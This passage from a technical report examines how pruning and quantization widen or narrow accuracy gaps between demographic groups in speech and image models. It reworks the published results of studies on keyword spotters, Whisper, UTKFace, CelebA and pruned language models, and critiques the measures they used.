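With two groups, the smaller one has the larger gradient. Suppose 80% of the training data come from group A and 20% from group B. At a minimum of the average loss, the average slope is zero in every direction:

0.8 × g(A) + 0.2 × g(B) = 0, so g(B) = −4 × g(A)

Group B's gradient points the opposite way and is four times as long, the same ratio as the gradient norms in the table above. Tran and colleagues prove this relationship, but the following consequence for pruning is this report's own calculation.

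If pruning changes the weights only slightly, the slope term dominates. When group B makes up 20% of the data, a change that lowers group A's loss by 0.01 then raises group B's by 0.04, or 4 times as much. The average changes by 0.8 × (−0.01) + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0, so a developer who tracks only the average sees no effect. If group B makes up 10% of the data, its loss rises by 9 times as much as group A's falls, and if it makes up 5%, by 19 times as much.

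The calculation does not imply that the smaller group always loses. Removing different weights could move the network in the opposite direction, which would lower group B's loss by 0.04 and raise group A's by 0.01. Curvature then adds to both groups' losses. Suppose |d| is 0.2 and the curvature along this direction is 1 for group A and 3 for group B:

| Change in loss | Group A (80%) | Group B (20%) | Average |
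|---|---|---|---|
| Slope term | −0.01 | +0.04 | 0 |
| Curvature term | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.028 |
| Total | +0.01 | +0.10 | +0.028 |
| Total if d points the other way | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.028 |

The average loss rises by 0.028 in both cases, but group B's loss rises by 0.10 in one and 0.02 in the other. Two pruned models with the same average loss can therefore have very different losses on a small group.

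This result assumes that training reached a minimum of the plain average loss. If the developer fills each training batch with equal numbers from both groups, as Hutiri and colleagues did with men and women in their keyword-spotting study, the two gradients have equal lengths and the multiplier is 1. A penalty on large weights prevents the gradients from cancelling exactly. The result applies to the training data, so the losses for new speakers may not balance in the same way.

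### The face-image experiment

Tran and colleagues tested their theory on UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. They trained ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million weights, to predict the ethnicity label. They then removed increasing shares of the smallest weights and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

The largest group, White, made up 42% of the photographs, and the smallest, Others, made up 7%. Before pruning, the network was much less accurate for Others and had a larger gradient norm for that group. As pruning increased, accuracy for Others fell sharply, while accuracy for the White group hardly changed and even rose under heavy pruning.

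This pattern fits the theory, but it could also arise because the network's task in this experiment is to predict the group itself. A pruned network that answers "White" more often when it is unsure will become more accurate for White faces and less accurate for Others, even if it still represents both equally well. Iofinova and colleagues found a similar shift in networks that predict 40 attributes of celebrity photographs. For each attribute, the unpruned networks gave the rarer answer about 90% as often as it was correct, and networks with 99.5% sparsity gave it 81% as often. The closest equivalent in keyword spotting would be a model that stops recognizing a rare keyword, not one that stops recognizing a common keyword in a rare accent.

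Tran and colleagues also tested a small network that again predicted ethnicity, but they compared its accuracy across age groups instead of ethnic groups. Heavier pruning did not widen the gap in this test. Without any correction for fairness, the difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-served age groups was 17.9 percentage points at 30% sparsity, 18.6 at 50%, 15.2 at 70% and 13.4 at 90%. Overall accuracy stayed between 53% and 56%.

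Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Act*, repeated the ethnicity task with a network designed for mobile devices. At 90% sparsity, Others lost about 10 points more accuracy than the average. But this was on the photographs used for training. When they divided people by both ethnicity and gender, they also reported results for new photographs:

| Sparsity | Extra loss for hardest-hit group, training photographs | Extra loss for hardest-hit group, new photographs |
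|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.0 points | 3.1 points |
| 92.5% | 30.7 points | 3.6 points |

The extra loss is the group's drop in accuracy minus the overall drop. One likely reason the columns differ is that the full network had memorized photographs from the small groups. Pruning removed those memories, but they had never helped with new faces. At 90% sparsity, accuracy on new photographs still fell 8.9 points more for the hardest-hit group than for the least-affected one.

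### Limits of the theory

The bound is the most that a group's loss could rise, and the actual rise may be smaller. In the first example, the limit was 0.575 for group B and 0.175 for group A. If pruning changes the network in a direction that barely affects group B's loss, that loss may not rise at all, while group A's rises by nearly 0.175.

The bound also increases with every weight removed, but actual errors often don't. In Iofinova and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy on the 40 attributes rose from 90.4% without pruning to 91.5% at 98% sparsity. One reason is that the network keeps training as it loses weights, which may improve it. Another is that the approximation behind the bound is reliable only for small changes. Removing 90% of the weights, or a whole layer, is a large change, so the remainder that the approximation ignores may be bigger than the other two terms.

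Loss can also change without a change in accuracy. If a model's score for a wake word falls from 0.95 to 0.70 and the threshold is 0.5, the loss rises but the device still responds.

Tran and colleagues state that for any two groups, the larger one has a gradient norm no greater than the smaller one's. Their proof covers only datasets with two groups, and the claim can fail with three. Suppose three groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, and the network has a single weight. If the slopes of their losses are 0.3, −0.5 and 0, in that order, they satisfy the condition for a minimum, because 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0. The smallest group then has a gradient norm of zero, lower than that of either larger group. This could happen if its speech lies between that of the other two groups, so that the compromise between them suits it best.

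Their experiments still support a link between group size and gradient norm. UTKFace has similar numbers of men and women, and at first the network had a larger gradient norm for men. When the researchers duplicated the men's photographs enough times, the men's gradient norm fell below the women's. The original difference also shows that balanced data don't guarantee equal gradients in practice, perhaps because training stopped before reaching an exact minimum.

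Good and colleagues looked more systematically for unequal effects in balanced data, using four image collections with equal numbers of examples in every class. They trained 30 networks for each combination of architecture and collection, and pruned them to sparsities from 50% to 98%. For each class, they measured the difference between its accuracy and overall accuracy, as a proportion of overall accuracy. Heavy magnitude pruning increased these relative differences, while light pruning reduced them.

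The measure can grow even if the gap in percentage points does not. In Good and colleagues' example, two classes fall from 90% and 70% accuracy to 70% and 50%, which keeps the gap at 20 points but raises the measure by a third. Lower overall accuracy is probably not the whole explanation, because removing weights at random did not increase the relative differences at any sparsity.

Some classes can be harder to classify than others even when all have the same number of examples. Cats and dogs look more alike than cats and lorries, so more of their images lie close to the network's decision boundary. A speech dataset with the same number of recordings for each accent can likewise include an accent in which two of the keywords sound nearly identical.

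### The long-tail explanation

In many datasets, a few kinds of example are very common and many others, the "long tail", appear only a few times each. Another possible explanation is that a network may use much of its capacity for these rare cases, so pruning would remove what it needs to handle them but have little effect on average accuracy.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, provide much of the evidence for this view. They trained 30 networks at each level of magnitude pruning on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested whether accuracy on each class changed more or less than average:

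| Sparsity | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significantly different change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.7% | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

With 1,000 tests at the 5% level, about 50 classes would appear significant by chance, so the result at 30% sparsity is weak evidence. At 50% sparsity and above, far more classes were significant than chance would explain. Some of these classes did better than average and others worse, but the losses were larger than the gains.

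The researchers also identified the images for which the pruned networks' most common prediction differed from that of the unpruned networks. At 90% sparsity, these made up about 10% of the test images. Unpruned networks classified only 40% of them correctly, compared with 81% of the rest. 85 volunteers examined a sample and judged that 44% of the affected images required a choice between very similar classes, compared with 9% of the others, and that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. Many of the affected images are therefore ambiguous or mislabelled rather than rare, and there is no harm when a pruned network no longer reproduces a wrong label.

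These ImageNet results concern classes of objects. A follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020), studied groups of people by training networks to recognize blond hair in CelebA's celebrity photographs. Blond women made up 14% of the training data and blond men only 0.85%. Pruning the networks to 95% sparsity lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but it raised the false positive rate, the share of non-blond people labeled blond, by 50% for men and 6% for women. The paper links this difference to the shortage of blond men in the training data.

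The actual error rates, calculated here from the published baselines and relative increases, give a different picture:

| | False positives, before and after | False negatives, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.93%, 1.39% | 62.7%, 67.9% |
| Women | 4.12%, 4.38% | 19.1%, 26.8% |

False positives are errors on men who aren't blond, a group that is common in the data. Errors on blond men, the rare group, are false negatives. The false negative rate rose by 5.3 points for men and 7.7 for women, but the long-tail explanation predicts a larger rise for men. The unpruned networks already missed 63% of blond men, so pruning may have had little accuracy left to remove. Either way, the experiment is weaker evidence for the long-tail explanation than it appears from the 50% figure. Hooker and colleagues offer the loss of rare and atypical cases only as one hypothesis.

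High sparsity does not always have large unequal effects either. Iofinova and colleagues also used CelebA, but ranked weights across the whole network, trained for longer and had each network predict 40 attributes at once. They measured bias amplification, which is how much a network exaggerates the link between an attribute and a group, for example by labelling too many women as wearing earrings. Bias amplification did not increase significantly at 90% to 95% sparsity, but above 95% both it and the share of uncertain predictions increased.

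Pruning barely changed bias amplification in networks trained on a single attribute, like those in the blond-hair study. But bias amplification in these networks was already high before pruning, about as high as in the 40-attribute networks at 99.5% sparsity.

### Testing the explanations on a model

The gradient argument is a reason to check groups with high losses or many scores near the threshold, even if they are common in the data. The long-tail explanation is instead a reason to check people whose way of speaking is rare in the training data, even if the model currently handles them well.

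To see which explanation fits better, a developer can record, before pruning, the average distance of each test speaker's scores from the threshold and the number of training recordings with the same accent. After pruning, the developer can use a regression to see which of the two better predicts the rise in each speaker's errors. Comparing individual speakers works better than comparing five or six groups, because the rarest groups often also have the most scores near the threshold.

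For light pruning without retraining, the developer can also estimate the slope term, g · d, directly. The developer computes the gradient of each group's loss on held-out recordings, multiplies each entry by the change in that weight and adds up the results. Unlike the bound, this estimate can be positive or negative, so it can indicate which group will gain and which will lose. Heavy pruning or layer removal changes the model too much for this estimate to work, so the developer has to measure each group's errors on the pruned model.

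## What pruning did to error gaps in experiments

Three studies have measured how pruning affects accuracy gaps between groups in speech models. They differ in which parts of the network they removed and how much they retrained it afterward.

| Study | Models | What pruning removed | Retraining | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hutiri and colleagues | 169 small keyword spotters | 20% to 90% of weights | Whole network | Gender |
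| Ginjala and colleagues | Five sizes of Whisper | 50% of weights | None | Ethnicity, accent |
| Kolluri and colleagues | Three recognizers with Whisper encoders | Two to eight encoder layers | One small connecting network | Ethnicity, gender, age, income, accent |

### Keyword spotting

At 20% and 50% sparsity, the median changes in the keyword spotters' MCC and reliability bias were both close to zero, and most models stayed near the median. Above 50%, accuracy fell, reliability bias rose, and both varied more between models. However, at every sparsity level, some models became more accurate and some became less biased.

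The network trained for ten more passes through the data while pruning removed its weights. The learning rate made no difference at 20% sparsity but a large difference at high sparsity. At 90% sparsity and the smallest learning rate, 0.00001, median reliability bias rose by 0.18. But median MCC fell by more than 0.5, to less than half its starting value, so few developers would ship such a model.

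The low accuracy also inflates the bias figure, because reliability bias is a relative measure. Suppose a model scores 0.854 for men and 0.846 for women before pruning, and 0.328 and 0.272 afterwards. Its reliability bias rises by 0.18, from about 0.01 to 0.19, while the gap between the scores grows from 0.008 to 0.056. In a model that still scored 0.85 overall, a gap of 0.056 would give a reliability bias of only about 0.07.

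Hutiri and colleagues suggest that the learning rate may steer the network towards patterns that favour one gender. A simpler explanation is that ten passes were too few for the network to recover at a rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of the largest rate they tried (0.001). A developer could check this by retraining at the lower rate for many more passes. If the gap closes as accuracy returns, the cause was incomplete retraining.

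The pruning schedule had a smaller effect. Raising sparsity quickly at first and then more slowly gave higher accuracy and lower, less variable reliability bias than holding it constant, especially at high sparsity. Whether pruning happened every 10 steps or every 100 made no significant difference.

These settings predict the loss of accuracy much better than they predict the change in the gap. In the researchers' analysis of variance, sparsity alone accounts for about 41% of the variation in the change in accuracy, and learning rate alone for about 26%. For the change in reliability bias, the figures are about 10% and 6%, and 42% of the variation remains unexplained. A developer can therefore choose sensible pruning settings in advance, but still has to measure the gap in the resulting model.

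Choices made before pruning also affected how much reliability bias rose. It rose more in the low-latency network than in the standard one, and more at 8 kHz than at 16 kHz, particularly with small learning rates. It rose least on the two English datasets, which have the most recordings. Dataset size probably doesn't fully explain this, because bias rose more on German than on French even though the German dataset is 13% larger. Kinyarwanda showed no clear trend.

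Removing more than half the weights can sharply increase the gender gap, a finding for which the survey by Lin and colleagues cites this study, but better settings largely avoided the problem on at least one dataset. For the standard network at 16 kHz on Google Speech Commands, the most accurate pruned models had an average MCC of 0.885 and a reliability bias of 0.014, compared with 0.877 and 0.012 for the most accurate unpruned model. The pruned figure looks somewhat better than it should because the researchers picked the best of many models.

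### Removing half of Whisper's weights

Ginjala and colleagues asked whether the results of fairness tests on full-precision speech recognizers still hold for the compressed versions people use. They tested five sizes of Whisper, from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters, and three smaller models distilled from Whisper. They ran each model at 16 bits, at 8 bits and with two 4-bit methods, and separately pruned the five original models. Staying within one family let them compare sizes without also comparing different companies' designs.

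They used Wanda to prune half the weights in the linear layers of both the encoder and the decoder, without retraining. They calibrated the pruning on 128 audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech. They then compared ethnic groups on Fair-Speech and accents on Common Voice, and tested three of the pruned models on AfriSpeech-200. For each recording, they measured the word error rate, the missing and inserted words, and whether the transcript contained a repetitive loop.

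Their main measure, "temporal taxation", converts a group's errors into the time needed to correct them:

correction time per minute of speech = WER × seconds per correction × words per minute

They assumed that each correction takes five seconds, and their results imply a speaking rate of about 93 words per minute. Before pruning, Whisper-large-v3 got 9.8% of words wrong for Black speakers and 3.3% for Asian speakers, the group with the lowest error rate. At that speaking rate, Black speakers would have about nine errors to correct per minute of speech, taking 45 seconds, and Asian speakers about three, taking 15 seconds, a gap of 30 seconds.

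Pruning raised the error rate by 7.89 points for Black speakers and 0.43 points for Asian speakers, and the difference in correction time grew to 64 seconds. This figure depends on how long each correction is assumed to take. At two seconds each, the difference grows from 12 to 25 seconds, and at eight, from 48 to 102. The relative increase is 111% in every case because the formula only multiplies the gap in error rates by a constant. The measure suits dictation and captions, where somebody corrects the text, better than voice commands, which people usually repeat.

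The other groups lost much less accuracy than Black speakers. Error rates rose by 1.50 points for Middle Eastern speakers and 1.47 for Pacific Islanders, and did not change significantly for Hispanic or White speakers. Black speakers made 29% of the recordings but accounted for more than 80% of the rise in the average error rate. A developer would probably notice that rise, but could not tell from the average that most of it came from one group.

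Missing words account for 61% of the increase for Black speakers and 34% of the much smaller increase for Asian speakers. Ginjala and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that Wanda removes weights needed for rarer kinds of speech, but they could not test that directly. The calibration recordings are one possible cause, since audiobooks may not activate the weights that matter for other ways of speaking. But in *Less Is More?* (2025), a study of pruned language models that summarize opinions, the choice of calibration data had little effect on fairness, and the pruning method had more. A developer can test this for a particular model by pruning it twice with different calibration recordings and comparing the error gaps.

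#### Why the ratio fell in the smallest models

The group ratio, here Black speakers' error rate divided by Asian speakers', rose by 58% in Whisper-large-v3 but fell by 56% in Whisper-tiny. The table shows the other sizes. Its third column is calculated from the published times, with one point of WER corresponding to about 4.6 seconds.

| Model | Gap in correction time, seconds per minute | Gap in WER, points | Change in ratio |
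|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-base | 100 → 124 | 21.7 → 26.8 | −34% |
| Whisper-small | 59 → 89 | 12.7 → 19.3 | −2% |
| Whisper-medium | 37 → 71 | 8.1 → 15.2 | +35% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 30 → 64 | 6.5 → 13.8 | +58% |

In Whisper-base, the gap grew while the ratio fell by a third. If its ratio was 3 before pruning, about the same as for Whisper-large-v3, pruning would have raised the error rate from about 11% to 27% for Asian speakers and from about 33% to 54% for Black speakers. Black speakers' error rate would have risen by more percentage points, but Asian speakers' would have multiplied by 2.5 and Black speakers' by only 1.7. The small networks had little spare capacity, so removing half their weights worsened recognition for everyone, and error rates rose the most proportionally for the group that started with few errors.

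Pruning widened the gap by similar amounts at all four model sizes in the table: 5.1 points in Whisper-base, 6.6 in Whisper-small, 7.1 in Whisper-medium and 7.3 in Whisper-large-v3. Ginjala and colleagues describe the unequal effect of pruning as growing steadily with model size, which is true of the ratio. The main difference between sizes is that the large model stayed accurate for Asian speakers and the small ones did not. A falling ratio is therefore not a reason to prune a small model.

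On Common Voice, the gap between the worst- and best-served accents widened at all five model sizes, by 29% to 70%. In Whisper-large-v3, the difference in correction time between Indian- and Canadian-accented speakers rose from 35 to 59 seconds per minute. Several of these comparisons include the small groups of African- and Canadian-accented speakers, so the individual percentages are rough.

The results cover one pruning method at one sparsity, and one released version of each model. Ginjala and colleagues argue that the increase for Black speakers is probably an underestimate, because people read the test sentences aloud and recognizers usually have more trouble with spontaneous speech. This argument does not work well for Fair-Speech, because its participants spoke their commands instead of reading them, as Herron and colleagues note.

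The pattern of zeros tested in these experiments also does not suit most hardware. Ginjala and colleagues tried pruning Whisper-small in a pattern that some chips can exploit, where two of every four weights are zero, but dropped the method after the model's error rate on 20 recordings was 194%.

### Removing whole layers

Removing layers makes a model smaller and faster on ordinary hardware. Kolluri and colleagues tested layer removal on a speech recognizer in which a small network, called a projector, converts the output of a Whisper encoder into input for a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, which writes the text. They used encoders with 12, 24 and 32 layers, and removed the top two, four, six or eight. Each time, they retrained the projector from scratch on 100 hours of Common Voice, without retraining the encoder or language model. They counted a model as usable if its average error rate was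 at most 40%.

With the 32-layer encoder, the word error rates on Fair-Speech were:

| Group | Full encoder | 2 layers removed | 4 removed | 6 removed | 8 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 13.7% | 13.1% | 16.3% | 22.2% | 26.5% |
| Native Hawaiian | 13.4% | 13.7% | 17.8% | 24.7% | 31.4% |
| Hispanic | 20.0% | 19.2% | 22.5% | 27.5% | 33.9% |
| White | 20.6% | 20.1% | 22.7% | 28.4% | 31.7% |
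| Native American | 21.5% | 19.0% | 22.1% | 29.0% | 33.5% |
| Middle Eastern and North African | 23.0% | 22.3% | 26.0% | 34.2% | 37.3% |
| Black | 27.2% | 28.1% | 34.3% | 42.8% | 51.0% |
| Average | 21.6% | 21.1% | 25.2% | 32.0% | 37.6% |

Removing two layers slightly lowered the average error rate but raised the worst-served group's by 0.9 points. A developer who tracked only the average would have seen a smaller, more accurate model. Nearly all of the improvement came from Native American speakers, whose error rate fell by 2.5 points. Only their rate and Black speakers' rate changed significantly.

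This early result is weaker than its p-value of 0.009 suggests, because Kolluri and colleagues trained each version only once. Starting the projector from different random weights might change a group's error rate by a point even without pruning. Their significance test does not account for this variation, since it only resamples the test recordings. Training the full and pruned versions from five seeds each would show whether the 0.9-point difference comes from pruning or from the random starting weights.

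The evidence that the gap grows with heavier pruning is much stronger. By eight layers, the error rate had risen by 23.8 points for Black speakers and 12.8 for Asian speakers, and the gap between the two groups had grown at every step, from 13.5 to 24.5 points. The trend was similar in the 24-layer encoder, where losing six layers widened the gap from 14.5 to 20.8 points. Chance in a single training run is unlikely to produce such a steady trend twice.

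#### What each measure supports

The ratio of Black speakers' error rate to Asian speakers' rose from 1.99 to 2.15 after two layers were pruned, then fell to 1.92 after eight. Pruning eight layers multiplied the error rate by 1.87 for Black speakers and 1.93 for Asian speakers, so the final ratio is not evidence that pruning hurt Black speakers more in proportion to their starting error rate.

The full model made 13.5 more mistakes per 100 words for Black speakers than for Asian speakers, and in the pruned model this gap was 24.5. The pruned model did worst on Black speakers, getting more than half of their words wrong, though its average error of 37.6% still counted as usable.

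The fall in the headline ratio also depends on the choice of comparison group, whose low error rate nearly doubled. Compared with White speakers instead, Black speakers fared worse on both measures, with the gap growing from 6.6 to 19.3 points and the ratio from 1.32 to 1.61.

A ratio close to 1 can be misleading by itself because error rates can be high for both groups. With eight layers removed, the 12-layer encoder had a ratio of 1.13, but its error rates were 92% for Asian speakers and 104% for Black speakers.

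#### Gender, age and income

Men had more errors than women before pruning, and the gap grew from 3.3 to 11.1 points after eight layers were pruned. The ethnicity gap may explain some of this. If men made a larger share of the recordings among Black speakers than among other groups, an increase in errors for Black speakers would also raise the average for men. Kolluri and colleagues analysed each attribute separately, so their results cannot show how much of the gender gap would remain among speakers of the same ethnicity.

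The gap between age groups narrowed, although no group's error rate fell. People aged 46 to 65 started with the highest error rate, but it rose by only 9.9 points after eight layers were pruned. The rate for people aged 31 to 45 rose by 19.8 points, from 21.2% to 41.0%, which left them with the highest error rate of any age group. The mix of ethnicities in each group may again explain part of the change.

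Low-income speakers were 5.9 points behind affluent ones before pruning and 7.2 points behind after it, while the ratio of the two groups' error rates fell from 1.36 to 1.24. This gap changed little compared with those for ethnicity and gender.

#### Results on Common Voice

On Common Voice, the error rate with the 32-layer encoder rose from 11.1% to 17.8% for American accents and from 15.8% to 24.8% for Indian and other South Asian accents. Kolluri and colleagues conclude that accent gaps there persisted but did not clearly widen, because the ratio between the two error rates went from 1.42 to 1.39. However, the gap in percentage points grew by about half, from 4.7 to 7.0.

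On Common Voice, as on Fair-Speech, the ratio fell slightly while the gap in points grew, so the results on the two datasets differ less than the conclusion implies. The gap grew less on Common Voice, though, and the average got worse as soon as the first two layers were removed, so the damage was visible there. The gap may have grown less because the projector had been trained on Common Voice and was therefore better suited to its recordings.

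The Dutch model always made between 1.1 and 1.3 times as many errors for speakers from Belgium as for speakers from the Netherlands, and it made about 1.3 times as many for men as for women. Neither ratio rose consistently. The Danish model got more than 35% of words wrong before pruning, and there were too few labelled Danish speakers for a useful comparison.

In both Whisper studies, pruning reduced accuracy on Fair-Speech most for Black speakers, even though the studies used different pruning methods and decoders. Both tested the same 593 people, so their results are not independent. Testing new speakers would add more evidence than another pruning experiment on Fair-Speech.

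### A different kind of bias in speech models

*On the social bias of speech self-supervised models* (2024) tested networks that learn general features of speech from unlabelled recordings. It measured whether their internal representations associate some groups' voices with more positive or negative speech, rather than counting recognition errors. Removing whole rows of weights generally weakened these associations, and in one network those for age and native language reversed. Removing individual weights gave mixed results, although it usually reduced the age association.

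A network can lose such an association and still misrecognize one group more often. These results are a reason to test pruning's effects on associations and errors separately. They do not contradict the Whisper results.

### Earlier work on images

The concern that pruning harms some groups more than others came largely from image models. In the blond-hair experiment by Hooker and colleagues, nearly all of the 50% rise in men's false positives came from older men, whose rate rose from 1.1% to 2.3%, plausibly because the pruned networks more often mistook grey or white hair for blond. The rate for young men rose only from 0.81% to 0.86%.

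When false positives and false negatives are counted together, pruning raised the error rate by about a quarter for both men (from 2.4% to 3.0%) and women (from 7.2% to 8.9%). Women's error rate stayed at 3.0 times men's, but the gap between them grew from 4.8 to 6.0 percentage points. The finding that pruning hurt men more therefore holds for only one kind of error.

Iofinova and colleagues, who found no significant increase in bias at 90% to 95% sparsity, used a different measure:

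bias amplification = women's share of predicted cases − women's share of true cases

This version of the measure applies to an attribute more common among women. If women make up 80% of the people who wear earrings and 85% of those the network labels as wearing them, the measure equals 0.05. It captures stereotyped predictions but can stay at zero while one group's error rate rises, so this finding does not refute the earlier one.

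The two studies also trained and pruned their networks differently. Iofinova and colleagues' pruned networks were more accurate than the unpruned ones at up to 99.5% sparsity, while Hooker and colleagues' networks lost accuracy at 70% sparsity and above. Careful retraining may have prevented an increase in bias, but the experiments do not isolate its effect.

Bias began to rise at slightly lower sparsities in MobileNet, a network designed for phones, than in the larger network. The attributes with the most bias amplification before pruning also tended to have the most afterwards. Differences between attributes in the unpruned networks explained 73% of the variation at the highest sparsities.

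### Stereotyped answers from pruned language models

Phones and other small devices increasingly run language models too. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) tested three models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters. Each question described a situation and asked something the description didn't give enough information to answer, such as which of two people did something wrong. The model could choose the person or group that matched a stereotype, the other person or group, or the correct answer, which was that nobody could tell. A model that guesses at random gives the stereotyped answer a third of the time.

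The researchers pruned the models at random, by magnitude and with Wanda, at sparsities from 10% to 70%, and asked 12,148 questions five times each. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. With Wanda, the results were:

| Model | Stereotyped answers: unpruned | 50% sparsity | 70% sparsity | Rise in perplexity at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% | 46.5% |
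| Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% | 3.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% | 27.6% |

Mistral-7B at 50% sparsity is the clearest example of how checking only perplexity can miss bias. Its perplexity hardly changed, but it gave stereotyped answers far more often than chance.

Rath and Maliakkal conclude that Wanda preserves language ability while amplifying bias the most. At 50% sparsity, the results for only one of their three models support this. Wanda left the other two almost unchanged, and magnitude pruning made Phi-3.5-mini give stereotyped answers about 34% of the time, compared with 14% after Wanda.

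They also report that at 70% sparsity, models gave stereotyped answers to 48% to 59% of the questions that had never drawn one before. A question counted if at least one of five attempts produced a stereotyped answer. If a model guessed independently each time, 87% of questions would count, so much of the increase may reflect guessing instead of new stereotypes. Gemma's rate of 33.2% is about what guessing would produce.

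None of this measures how well the models serve different groups of users. A model can give everyone the same stereotyped answer, or answer without stereotypes and still misunderstand questions written in one dialect. The study's hardware results apply more widely. Every pruned model took up as much storage as the original and ran no faster on an Apple computer, because the software stored the zeros and multiplied by them like any other number. A developer who pruned Whisper the same way, without a file format and a chip that exploit the zeros, would get the larger gap between groups without a smaller or faster model.

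### When pruning widened the gap

Removing half the weights hardly changed the gender gap in keyword spotters but more than doubled the gap between Black and Asian speakers in Whisper-large-v3, so the speech experiments do not support a general safe level of sparsity. Retraining may explain the difference, since the keyword spotters continued training and Whisper did not. But the keyword study also balanced its training data by gender and did not compare ethnic groups. Pruning Whisper to 50% sparsity, retraining it and measuring the same speakers again would help separate these explanations.

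The gap in error rate between the worst- and best-served groups, measured in percentage points, usually widened once pruning had clearly raised the average error rate. This held for ethnicity in both Whisper studies and for English accents on Common Voice, but not for age. The ratio between the two groups' error rates changed much less consistently, and often fell when the best-served group's error rate grew by the largest factor. Where pruned networks kept their accuracy, as the keyword spotters did at up to 50% sparsity, the typical gap changed little.

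A stable average is not enough to approve a pruned model, because accuracy can fall for one group while it rises for another. The choice of test speakers matters just as much. Removing half the weights of Whisper-large-v3 would have appeared almost harmless if the test set had included only White and Hispanic speakers. Developers should therefore measure every group's error rate at each pruning level and stop before it starts to rise for the worst-served group.

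## Quantizing and distilling the model

Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the original. Developers often combine the two, for example by storing a distilled model at 4 bits per weight.

### Rounding weights to 8 and 4 bits

A weight can take 256 different values at 8 bits and only 16 at 4 bits. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, spaces these values evenly. As *LQ-LoRA* (2023) describes, it takes a block of weights and computes a step size from the largest one:

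step = largest absolute weight / (2^(bits − 1) − 1)

The software divides each weight by the step, rounds the result to a whole number, and stores that number. To use the weight, it multiplies the stored number by the step. For a block with the weights 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04, the step is 0.70 / 127 = 0.0055 at 8 bits and 0.70 / 7 = 0.1 at 4 bits. The last column uses NF4, a 4-bit method with uneven steps.

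| Original weight | 8 bits, even steps | 4 bits, even steps | 4 bits, NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| −0.31 | −0.309 | −0.30 | −0.28 |
| 0.12 | 0.121 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.04 | 0.039 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Average error | 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.014 |

When 4-bit quantization uses evenly spaced levels, any weight smaller in magnitude than a fourteenth of the largest becomes zero, so coarse quantization also prunes the model slightly. As with pruning, losing a weight matters most for groups whose voices produce strong inputs to it.

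One very large weight makes the steps coarser for its whole block. If the largest weight were 2.8 instead of 0.70, the 4-bit step would be 0.4, and both 0.12 and 0.04 would round to zero. Small blocks limit this damage. *Towards Green AI* (2026) describes a popular 8-bit method that also limits it by keeping a few columns with unusually large values at 16 bits.

### NF4, HQQ and calibration data

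*QLoRA* (2023) introduced 4-bit NormalFloat (NF4). The weights of a trained network roughly follow a normal distribution, so most are close to zero. NF4 places more of its 16 levels near zero and is designed to use each level equally often. In the example, NF4 keeps the smallest weight but stores −0.31 less accurately than evenly spaced levels do.

Badri and Shaji's *Half-Quadratic Quantization of Large Machine Learning Models* proposes half-quadratic quantization (HQQ), which keeps the levels evenly spaced but searches for their best position in each block. It compares the original weights with the restored ones, using a measure that gives less importance to a few large errors. Outliers therefore have less influence on how accurately it stores the other weights.

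NF4 and HQQ use only the weights, but some other methods also run calibration examples through the network. GPTQ rounds the weights in stages, adjusting the remaining ones to keep each layer's output on those examples close to the original. AWQ reduces the rounding error in weights that receive strong inputs. For example, it might double the 0.04 weight before rounding and halve its input to compensate. With a step of 0.1, the doubled weight rounds to 0.1 and then acts like a weight of 0.05, whereas the original would round to 0.

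As with Wanda pruning, calibration recordings mostly in one accent could therefore favour that accent. Ginjala and colleagues could not test this on Whisper because the standard GPTQ and AWQ software does not support that kind of speech model.

### Whisper at 8 bits

In *Efficient Compression of Multitask Multilingual Speech Models*, Palmeira Ferraz (2024) ran an early test of 8-bit Whisper models in dozens of languages. A sentence counted as changed if its word error rate moved by more than 5 percentage points in either direction. In whisper-large-v2, the changes looked similar for men and women and across age groups. But about a quarter of sentences changed in languages with less than 10 hours of training data, compared with almost none in languages with at least 5,000 hours. In whisper-tiny, the smallest model, nearly half of all sentences changed.

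A changed sentence may not be worse, and changing one word can move the WER of a ten-word sentence by 10 points. Gains and losses can also cancel out in a group's average. There were too few labelled recordings to compare accents.

Ginjala and colleagues later compared the WER for groups of English speakers, defined by accent or ethnicity, before and after 8-bit quantization. Across eight Whisper models and three test sets, the WER changed significantly in 7 of 427 comparisons. Four of the seven involved African accents with at most 101 clips, where the WER rose by 1.8 to 3.35 points. On the two larger test sets, the biggest significant increases were 0.40 points for US accents and 0.22 points for Black speakers.

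The effect is small but probably not zero. These seven results came from 6 of the 21 combinations of model and test set, and chance alone would produce a false positive in about one combination. Increases of about a point could also go unnoticed in the smallest accent groups. Ginjala and colleagues also quantized Granite-4.0-1b-speech, an IBM model with a different design. Its average error rate rose from 10.7% to 11.0%, and the ratio between Black and Asian speakers' error rates hardly changed, from 2.88 to 2.90.

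### Whisper at 4 bits

At 4 bits, the results depended heavily on model size. Ginjala and colleagues found that quantizing whisper-tiny with HQQ made it significantly less accurate for all seven accents in Common Voice. The WER rose by 5.45 points for Canadian accents and 13.19 points for African accents. This widened the gap between the two groups by 7.7 points, or 39%, but the ratio of their error rates rose by only 1% because both rates grew by a similar proportion. The result for African accents is based on 53 clips, so its exact size is uncertain.

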